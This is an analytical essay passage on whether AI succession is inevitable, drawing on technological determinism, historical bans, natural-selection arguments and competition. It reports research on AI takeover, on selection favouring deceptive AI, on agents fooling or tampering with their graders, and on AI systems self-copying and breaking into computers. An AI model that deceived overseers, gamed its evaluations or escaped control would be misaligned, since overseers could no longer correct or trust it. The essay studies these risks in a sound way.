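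Carr uses a road accident to explain which causes matter. Jones, who has been drinking, drives a car with faulty brakes round a blind corner and kills Robinson, who was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked. An inquiry will still focus on the drink, the brakes and the corner, because these also cause other accidents and people can do something about them.

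Carr meant this as an answer to people who exaggerate the role of chance in history, but it works equally well against people who exaggerate the role of destiny. Suppose a visitor told the inquiry that Robinson died because moving bodies tend to keep moving. This is true of every collision, so it wouldn't help the police decide what to investigate or the garage decide what to fix. Saying that AI is taking over because the universe tends towards greater intelligence is no more informative, even if it is true. An inquiry into AI succession would need to establish who paid for the systems, who gave them control of what, and why nobody stopped it.

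## Does technology develop along a fixed path?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor in the end even if people put barriers in its way. They think that if the people who built today's AI systems hadn't done so, others would have.

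This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that social choices barely alter. Scholars often use the term for a different claim. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) defines it as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and says that researchers who study science and technology have conclusively rejected that idea. Their rejection doesn't settle whether the Mechanize founders are right, because the founders' main claim is about what shapes technology.

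### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and his co-founders begin by observing that different people often invent the same thing soon after it becomes possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design the same day. AI seems to fit the pattern. The founders estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

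They also observe that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids, used currency and the concept of zero, and lived under monarchs with nobles and tax officials. The founders conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

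They accept that people can hold back a technology when something else does the job nearly as well. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. But nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many states built them despite efforts to stop the spread. They think AI is more like nuclear weapons. They also expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them. Someone using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended.

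The essay is about automating the economy, which does not go as far as succession. Whoever owns the robots would still decide what work the robots do. Full automation would take away much of ordinary people's bargaining power, since nobody would need their labour, but it would not by itself put AI systems in charge.

Barnett and colleagues also claim more than their argument supports. They write that AIs which fully replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", but a likely competitive advantage would make their creation likely, not inevitable.

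### What simultaneous invention shows

The evidence from simultaneous invention goes back at least to Ogburn and Thomas (1922), whose *Are Inventions Inevitable?* listed 148 cases. Kelly (2010) quotes their question about one of them: wasn't the electric railway inevitable once people had railways and electric motors?

Listing cases of multiple invention doesn't show how common it is. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) reviews about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72, more than one person succeeded or came close.

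The rate for ordinary research is far lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies and settles on a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else makes the same scientific discovery at about the same time. If that were the chance of someone finding a neglected idea in any given year, then

chance that nobody finds it in 20 years = 0.97^20 to 0.98^20 = 54 to 67 per cent

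Important ideas attract more people, so someone is more likely to find them. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody finds the idea in 20 years is 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the major ideas in human knowledge would probably have been found anyway, but that the minor ones might not have been.

Superintelligence would be part of the trunk, because its importance is obvious and several well-funded groups are trying to build it. So Mechanize's founders are probably right that no single inventor or company is essential to building it. In the terms used earlier, that makes superintelligence unavoidable for a single actor.

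Potter's list of inventions doesn't show that technologies are unavoidable. He took it from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions that changed history, so it includes only things that people made and adopted. Because it leaves out technologies that societies rejected, it can't be used to find out whether societies can turn one down.

The sociologist Robert Merton stated the conditions for inevitable discovery more carefully than Mechanize does. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem. A law, a taboo or a lack of money can leave too few investigators working on it. If a ban cut the yearly chance of a discovery from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that nobody had made it after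 20 years would rise from 12 per cent to 82 per cent.

Even without a ban, a technology can appear long after its prerequisites exist. The magazine Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Hourglasses need blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

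A different problem with the comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards is that the similarities include monarchs and hereditary nobles, which most countries have since abolished or left with ceremonial duties. So even if every society at a certain stage produces the same institution, people may be able to get rid of it later.

The Cold War is a better test, because historians know much more about it. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart for decades, and Clancy describes how their research diverged. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet both countries built hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. This looks like Clancy's trunk and branches, although the two militaries were hardly isolated, since each built these weapons largely because the other did.

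### Two replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) answers the essay point by point. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that wants AI to help workers instead of replacing them, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, as Mechanize does. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but people can push wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas and still loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

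The wheel shows that a society can know about a useful technology and not use it. It is weaker evidence that a society can do this while competing with others that use the technology. The Aztec empire fell within about two years of Cortés's arrival. Smallpox and Cortés's local allies contributed far more to its fall than carts did, but the case still gives little reason to think that a society can safely abstain alone.

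Drago's main example of steering technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power when fossil fuels were much cheaper, and production at scale brought the price down. But renewables are a substitute for fossil fuels, and Mechanize's founders already allow that people can restrict a technology when they have a substitute. Drago could reply that the substitute didn't exist until people chose to create it. This is a good reply, but it supports his case only if AI that assists workers can become as competitive as AI that replaces them, which he admits he can't guarantee.

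He also argues that people who really thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to work for it, yet Mechanize is hiring people to advance its cause. This repeats the lazy argument. Mechanize's founders say openly that they want to hasten automation, and someone can consistently believe that an event is certain and want it to happen sooner.

His strongest complaint is that nothing could count against the essay's thesis. If people refuse a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it didn't offer a decisive advantage or that it will be built later. To make the thesis testable, they would have to specify in advance which technologies offer such an advantage and by what date they will be built.

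Ilija Lichkovski argues, according to his colleague senyakk's critical response *human agency at stake*, that a few people and events have an outsized influence on history, so technological paths diverge instead of converging. He says a medieval peasant would have thought feudalism inevitable too.

One person does sometimes change the course of history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. But an invention usually depends less on any one person than peace does, because if one inventor passes up an idea, another can still develop it. Senyakk makes this point about movable type, which Lichkovski uses as an example of divergence. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg. It changed China much less than it later changed Europe, but Europeans did invent it again.

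Lichkovski's argument has a second gap. If small events can change the course of history, nobody should be certain of succession, but it doesn't follow that people can choose the course. Many outcomes may be possible even if nobody can control which one happens.

### Four technologies that people have held back

The essay lists several bans that failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the software spread over the internet within five years. In both cases one government tried to keep others from getting a technology it kept using itself. These failures are weak evidence of whether many governments could agree to leave a technology alone.

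The record of technological restraint is longer than most people realise. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists dozens of abandoned technologies, from radiological "death dust" to nuclear-powered aircraft. He thinks people underestimate this record because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they only planned. Some of his cases are weaker evidence of restraint, because the projects were too expensive or didn't work. Four technologies that people did have reasons to pursue make a fairer comparison with AI.

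| | Incentive to proceed | Difficulty of hiding it | Rule | How well it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak: scientific fame, a few would-be parents | Low in the laboratory, higher once there is a child to test | National bans in dozens of countries | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate: preventing inherited disease, perhaps enhancement | Much the same as for cloning | National laws and guidelines | One known breach, in 2018 |
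| Biological weapons | Moderate: cheap and deadly, but hard to control | Low: similar equipment makes vaccines | A 1972 treaty without inspections | A huge secret Soviet violation |
| Nuclear weapons | Strong: they deter invasion | High: large plants and rare materials | A 1968 treaty with inspections | Nine states have them |

Human cloning is the case where claims of inevitability most resemble today's claims about AI. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning. Dave Karpf, who has read WIRED magazine's old issues, quotes the physicist Richard Seed writing there in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001, the magazine's cover announced that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. A quarter of a century later, no human clone has been confirmed.

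Karpf thinks the forecasters wrongly pictured science as the work of a lone genius who breaks the rules. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team trying to clone a human would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, and everyone on the team would have risked their career for an experiment that would probably fail.

Mechanize's founders say cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample, but answer that a clone would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. The point about incentives is fair, but it narrows their thesis from the claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses to a claim about technologies with quick and overwhelming benefits.

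Karpf concludes that people shouldn't believe AI companies when they call human-level AI inevitable. But his own explanation makes the comparison with cloning less encouraging. He says that research develops where there are resources to support it, and investors who gave cloning almost nothing are giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Heritable gene editing* makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the pregnancy secret from the public, and a court later found that he had forged ethical approval. A third child with edited DNA was born the next year. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and not raised the alarm.

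The rule failed, and the people best placed to enforce it informally didn't do so. But the breach didn't lead to widespread embryo editing. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, the court sent He to prison for three years, and China tightened its law. The taboo may be weakening, since at least one American start-up raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing. Even so, a rule that is sometimes broken can be worth having if it keeps the number of cases at three instead of thousands.

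*Biological weapons* show how badly a rule can fail when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors, and President Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. It lost little because it had nuclear weapons, and as with nuclear power, restraint was easier for a country with an alternative.

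*Nuclear weapons* are Mechanize's strongest example, since no agreement prevented their invention and no state with a large arsenal has given them all up by choice. But they have spread less widely than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned, and South Africa dismantled finished bombs. American protection gave many allies an alternative to building their own bombs, and inspectors could monitor the few materials that a bomb requires.

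Geoengineering may be the hardest case for Mechanize to explain. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country might gain at least tens of billions a year, so it could benefit even if it paid the full cost alone. No country has done it, mostly because climate scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the research that would show whether it is safe. However, the benefits would come slowly, and the country that paid couldn't keep them from its rivals.

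### How AI compares

The incentive to build AI is stronger than in any of these cases except perhaps nuclear weapons, and it is more immediate because every improvement in AI gives its developer something to sell, whereas a half-finished bomb is useless. Maas notes that past restraint often concerned projects that would take a long time to reach an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that the value of AI is easier for developers to capture than that of geoengineering, and that a taboo is harder to establish once many researchers have built careers in a field.

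AI is easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons but harder than biological weapons. The most capable systems need enormous data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and a government would struggle to hide these. But as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. A finished model is a very large file, and once somebody publishes it, no government can recall the copies, as with encryption software.

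No international rule prohibits building AI systems capable of taking control, so nobody knows how well such a rule would work. It would have to work better than the nuclear rules have. Nine nuclear states are less dangerous than thirty, but if a single AI system could bring about succession, one violation might be enough to cause it. When He Jiankui broke the rules on editing human embryos, three children were affected and the world could respond afterwards, which might not be possible once an AI system had taken control.

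These differences make restraint harder for AI than for cloning or gene editing. The precedents show that people don't always build whatever they can, but they don't show that restraint would work for AI. Whether it would depends on the incentives to build AI, especially the rivalry between companies and between states, and on how much of AI a rule would have to cover. Developers would give up much less under a ban on systems that people couldn't switch off than under a ban on all AI.

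### Never, late or in another form

People who argue about these cases often fail to distinguish between a society never building a technology, building it late, and building it in a different form.

Cloning belongs in the first group so far, but nobody can be sure that a technology in that group will stay there. Mechanize's founders take advantage of this uncertainty when they say that barriers "only delay the inevitable". But some delays are so long that, for everyone alive at the start, the technology never arrives. Maas mentions that English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

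Delays can also reinforce themselves. Builders of nuclear power stations were learning to make them more cheaply until about 1970. Then, according to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn, which helped keep nuclear power expensive. This might happen less with AI, because a laboratory can keep improving a system it isn't allowed to sell.

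Full automation may take a long time even if nobody opposes it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. It also finds that they are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices fall at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. AI could speed this up by designing better robots. Until it does, AI systems will depend on people to build and repair the machines they run on.

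Delaying an inevitable change can affect how it happens as well as when. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described believer in technological determinism, compares how British colonies became independent. It argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but that Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's partition displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if full automation is coming, people who speed it up leave everyone else less time to prepare, and they should have to justify that.

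The third result is that people build the technology in a different form. This is easy to overlook because the technology seems to have gone ahead regardless. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, also planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States built thousands of hydrogen bombs, but none on that scale. Gene editing is a more encouraging example. Since 2023 regulators have approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood-forming cells. It uses the same tool He Jiankui used, but the patient's children don't inherit the change.

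AI could also take different forms. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose "white box agents" that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that people can step in during the work. They imagine a world in which programmers had never shared their code, and AI systems had therefore learned to produce finished software that no human could read. Programmers would have had little to do except accept or reject it. Unger and Narayanan argue that AI in law and medicine is closer to that imaginary world, because few records exist of how professionals reach their results.

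Mechanize's founders would answer that such collaboration won't last, and they may be right about many jobs. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human had little to add. If AI systems follow the same course in other work, collaboration will lose its productivity advantage and will need some other reason to continue.

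People don't have to be the most productive part of a system to stay in charge of it. Autopilots do most of the flying on modern airliners, but the rules still require two pilots. An airline could save money by dropping one, but its competitors have to follow the same rule, so it doesn't lose business to them by complying. A rule that kept humans in control of AI would also need to bind all competitors, including those in other countries.

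## Does natural selection guarantee that AI replaces humans?

Some writers doubt that any rule could keep humans in charge for long, because they expect natural selection to favour AI systems that get round it. The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a more precise version, arguing that competition will shape AI systems much as it shaped animals, and that this will probably be bad for people.

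### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions under which natural selection happens:

- *Variation*: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- *Inheritance*: descendants tend to resemble the individuals they came from.
- *Differing rates of propagation*: some variants survive and multiply more than others.

None of these mentions genes or living things, so we can check them against AI systems as companies now build them.

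AI models have plenty of variation, since companies offer many models and customers adapt them with instructions or extra training, but the range of designs is narrow. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will probably only try "a tiny corner" of the possible designs, because computing is expensive and they build on earlier work. Copying adds almost no variation, because a computer can copy a model exactly. New variants mostly appear when somebody changes a model on purpose.

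Inheritance is strong when a company retrains an existing model, because most of the old version carries over. It is weaker when the company trains a new one from scratch, but Hendrycks thinks it is still enough for natural selection, because developers reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked. Models can also pass on what they have learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with his muscles. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, studies how Lamarckian inheritance changes the speed of evolution.

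Models also spread at different rates. A popular model runs on more chips and has more successors, while companies usually retire a model when they have a better or cheaper one. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most obvious selection pressure today is training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on its task. Developers and users also replace models based on how the models perform after release, and this could matter more in future.

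So AI systems meet all three conditions, at least loosely. But that is weak evidence that they will replace humans, because web browsers meet the conditions too, and nobody expects browsers to take over the world. Hendrycks uses browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster rivals, and its maker, Microsoft, switched to a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

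### Hendrycks's argument

To get from selection to a loss of human control, Hendrycks needs several more premises. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition pushes companies and states to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and to supervise them less.
2. These systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
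4. The things that make animals and people unselfish will mostly not make AIs unselfish towards humans.
5. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.
6. If selfish AIs are also much more intelligent than humans, humans could lose control of their future.

He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's own traits spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law gives an advantage. Similarly, if a company can easily switch off one system but has built another into its daily operations, the company will tend to keep the one that is hard to remove, even if neither system wants to survive.

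Hendrycks defends the fourth step by going through the usual explanations of altruism. People help those who can return the favour, but he thinks advanced AIs will gain about as little from cooperating with humans as humans do from cooperating with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group of AIs might do better without human members.

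He presents all this as a warning. He calls the views of people who would welcome an AI takeover "deeply alarming", and he thinks unrestrained evolution would also be bad for AIs, because it could trap them in endless arms races. Most of the second half of his paper is about remedies. Developers could design training goals more carefully, inspect the inner workings of AI systems and give them an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation and cooperate to reduce the pressure to compete. He also advises against giving AIs rights in the next several decades, because that would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread.

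Hendrycks admits that each remedy has weaknesses but thinks a combination could work, writing that "it is possible to escape and thwart Darwinian logic". He therefore disagrees with anyone who cites him to show that succession is inevitable.

### How a small advantage grows

Selection is powerful because it compounds. Suppose AI systems make 1 per cent of a society's decisions and people make the other 99 per cent, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that AI's competitive advantage raises those odds by 10 per cent a year. Then

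odds after t years = (1/99) × 1.1^t

For AI systems to make 99 per cent of decisions, the odds have to reach 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times their starting value. If the odds grow by 10 per cent a year, that takes about 96 years. The change is easy to miss at first, because the share is only about 6 per cent after 20 years. It passes half after 48 years.

If rules remove the advantage at the start, the share stays at 1 per cent for as long as the rules hold. If the rules take effect after 20 years, it stays at about 6 per cent. If they make AI decisions slightly less attractive than human ones, the share falls. In Popper's terms, the forecast of 99 per cent describes a trend rather than a law, because it depends on the advantage lasting for most of a century.

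People could also let AI systems make 99 per cent of decisions and still stay in control, by keeping the few decisions that let people take back the rest.

### Selection depends on the environment

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes Lewontin's original wording, in which variants survive and reproduce at different rates "in different environments". White fur, for example, hides a hare on snow but exposes it on bare ground. Much of the environment for AI systems is what customers pay for and what governments allow, so people partly decide which systems are fit.

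Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how much this can matter. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of twenty AI agents that all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they were not fined for wrong answers but were charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with an altered copy of one of the most profitable agents.

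After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that punished mistakes and fallen from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens. The agents didn't know the payment rules, so they couldn't have adapted on purpose. In a comparison group where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, but the way the researchers' model rewrote the instructions may explain part of the improvement in the first market.

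This experiment is good evidence against the idea that selection pushes AI in one direction whatever people do, but it gives less reassurance that people will get what they want. The second market penalized working things out, and accuracy fell as a side effect, even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. Real customers would presumably stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice other side effects, such as an AI becoming harder to correct.

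Changing the rules can also change how aggressive AI agents are. In a simulation described in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of actions when agents competed to survive. When every agent survived and they competed to reproduce instead, the attacks stopped. The agents probably learned much of this behaviour from the human writing in their training data, so the result shows more about how they respond to different rules than about how they evolve.

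### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Selection made dogs less selfish towards people because people controlled which dogs reproduced. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because humans decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

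Domestication can produce dangerous results. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. What it produces depends on what the breeders want, so Hendrycks can't conclude from Lewontin's conditions alone that AIs will be selfish. He needs to show that people will select for selfish traits, by choice or by accident, or that they will lose control of the selection.

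AI also differs from wild animals in that somebody designs most of the variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out an equation that biologists use to separate design from selection. In words, it is

change in a trait's average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose half of all AI systems score 4 for autonomy and half score 6, so the average is 5, and companies make twice as many successors to the more autonomous ones because buyers prefer them. Selection alone would raise the average to about 5.3. But if developers design every successor to score one point lower than its parent, the average would fall to about 4.3, even with the same buyer preference. Developers could also design successors to be more autonomous than their parents, which would raise the average faster than selection alone.

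Selection also need not make AIs fitter if they design their own successors. Harris models this process and finds that, without further assumptions, fitness could even fall towards zero, with each generation designing a worse one. He thinks it would be odd for an intelligent designer to do this. In his model, fitness does reach its maximum if it has an upper limit and every AI has some chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. But since selection needs extra assumptions to produce successful AIs, it can't guarantee on its own that they will replace humans.

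Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers care about safety, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than aircraft and engineers understand less about how it works.

Another difference is that airline passengers risk their own lives when they choose an unsafe plane, while a company that buys a highly autonomous AI keeps the profit but shares the risk of losing control with everybody. Customer preferences therefore protect much less against unsafe AI than against unsafe planes.

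### When selection favours helping people

Selection can favour cooperation between agents that don't care about each other. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evolutionary tournaments of a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. When the game had only a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, strategies that cooperated with cooperators and punished betrayal could thrive. Hendrycks would reply that such cooperation works only while each side has something to offer.

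Butler thought machines would treat people kindly as long as the machines depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, turn his idea into a mathematical model. Copies of an AI system share the same software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them at once. Helping people insures AI systems against such faults if people are quicker to restore the systems that have helped them.

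Suppose a line of selfish AIs doubles every normal year but loses 99 per cent of its copies when a fault strikes, because nobody repairs them. A helpful line grows by only 80 per cent a year, because it spends resources on people, but they save half its copies after a fault. If there is one fault every ten years, then after ten years

selfish line: 2^9 × 0.01 ≈ 5 times its original size

helpful line: 1.8^9 × 0.5 ≈ 99 times its original size

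The helpful line wins easily. But if the selfish AIs learn to save half their copies, their population grows to 2^9 × 0.5 = 256 times its original size, and being helpful becomes a disadvantage.

Lo and Zhao find other ways for the advantage to disappear. As the number of AIs grows, people have less help to give each one. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection continues to favour some helpfulness, that amount may be too little for humans to survive. But in this model, AIs that can't restore themselves can't drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall when there are fewer people to repair them.

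These results come from mathematical models, and nobody knows whether real AI systems will fit them. But they show that selection can favour or eliminate helpful AIs, depending on how much AIs need people and how carefully people reward them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that selection could also begin to act on a human and an AI as a unit if children received AI devices with software inherited from their parents' devices.

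### Who does the selecting?

The main reply to the domestication argument is that breeders may select for the wrong traits. A business that has to approve every action its AI takes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so buyers have a reason to prefer systems that need less supervision. This could lead to AI succession even if nobody wants it, because each buyer only has to want a little more autonomy than the last system had.

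Breeders also have to judge what they are breeding. If an AI can gain computing power by seeming helpful as well as by being helpful, Harris's model predicts that selection will favour both deception and real ability. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That might reduce deception, but it would be hard to do for qualities such as honesty. Punishment can also encourage deception. In Lo and Zhao's model, penalties that are too weak don't discourage selfish behaviour, but ones that are too strong increase the incentive to evade the tests. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

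Control over selection could also pass to AI. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* quotes Steels as saying it is "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution. His claim is about how people will build AI and leaves open whether they will stay in control of it.

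Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than Müller and his colleagues do. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. They admit this is not yet evolution, but say it removes one of the obstacles. They also argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators measure how close a system is to being able to evolve, so they know when to step in.

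Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which escaped human control and competed to reproduce, as feral animals do, would be very dangerous. But they don't think losing human control has to lead to blind evolution, because superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own development. That may be right, and it is a good answer to the claim that AIs will evolve to be selfish, but it doesn't rule out succession. If AI systems decide which AI systems come next, and people can't overrule them, then control has already passed to AI, even if they plan the process carefully.

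For now, people make most of these decisions, so the word "evolution" can mislead. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers have a different kind of responsibility for what they make. Bryson (2025) argues in *Engineering and Responsibility* that even the effects of AI on human evolution are more like engineering, because people know what they are doing.

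### Do the most intelligent agents gain power?

Sutton's fourth step is that the most intelligent agents inevitably gain resources and power over time. Humans are the best evidence for this. Boudry and Friederich note that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the world's mammals by weight, and that many wild species survive only if people let them. Hendrycks quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

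Other species fit the rule less well. Hendrycks himself describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm that gets inside an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both. The fluke, which then lives in the animal's liver, controls the ant without being more intelligent than it. Intelligence also takes a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its energy at rest. Most species have survived without a brain like ours, and bacteria have lasted for billions of years without any brain.

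Intelligence didn't make humans dominant straight away, either. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were fairly scarce. Their numbers and power grew enormously only after they began to farm, trade and write. So humans' power over other animals came largely from their ability to pool knowledge and work in large groups. This is a problem for Sutton's claim about intelligent individuals, but it isn't very comforting, because AI systems can also share knowledge quickly and work in very large groups. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

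To replace humans, an intelligent agent also has to seek power, or have someone seek it on its behalf. *Instrumental succession* points out that human drives evolved to serve reproduction, whereas engineers build AI systems, so we shouldn't assume that AIs will want what animals want. The usual reply is that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If that is right, AIs could seek power without having evolved to do so, and domestication might not prevent it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry thinks this reasoning depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

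In human societies, power often comes from rules that other people accept, so the highest office doesn't always go to the most intelligent person. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was less than nine months old, but a council of adults governed on his behalf. People could end up in a similar position to Henry's, with the legal right to command AI systems that in practice make every important decision.

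People can also combine against someone who is stronger or cleverer than any one of them. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups have long joined together to resist would-be tyrants, while in many other species the strongest male takes what he wants. Hendrycks hopes that a coalition of humans and AIs could similarly restrain a dangerous AI, though he worries that the AIs in it might collude against the humans. Such a coalition works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, so people would have to form it before any AI system reached that point.

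## Does competition make succession impossible to stop?

For now, the people who would have to form such a coalition are competing to build the AI. Some writers think this competition will bring about succession even if almost everyone would prefer to keep humans in charge. This would be a coordination failure, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up with a result that none prefers.

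### One number in a table

Imagine two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Each can race to build AI systems capable of taking control, or hold back. The table gives the value of each result to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

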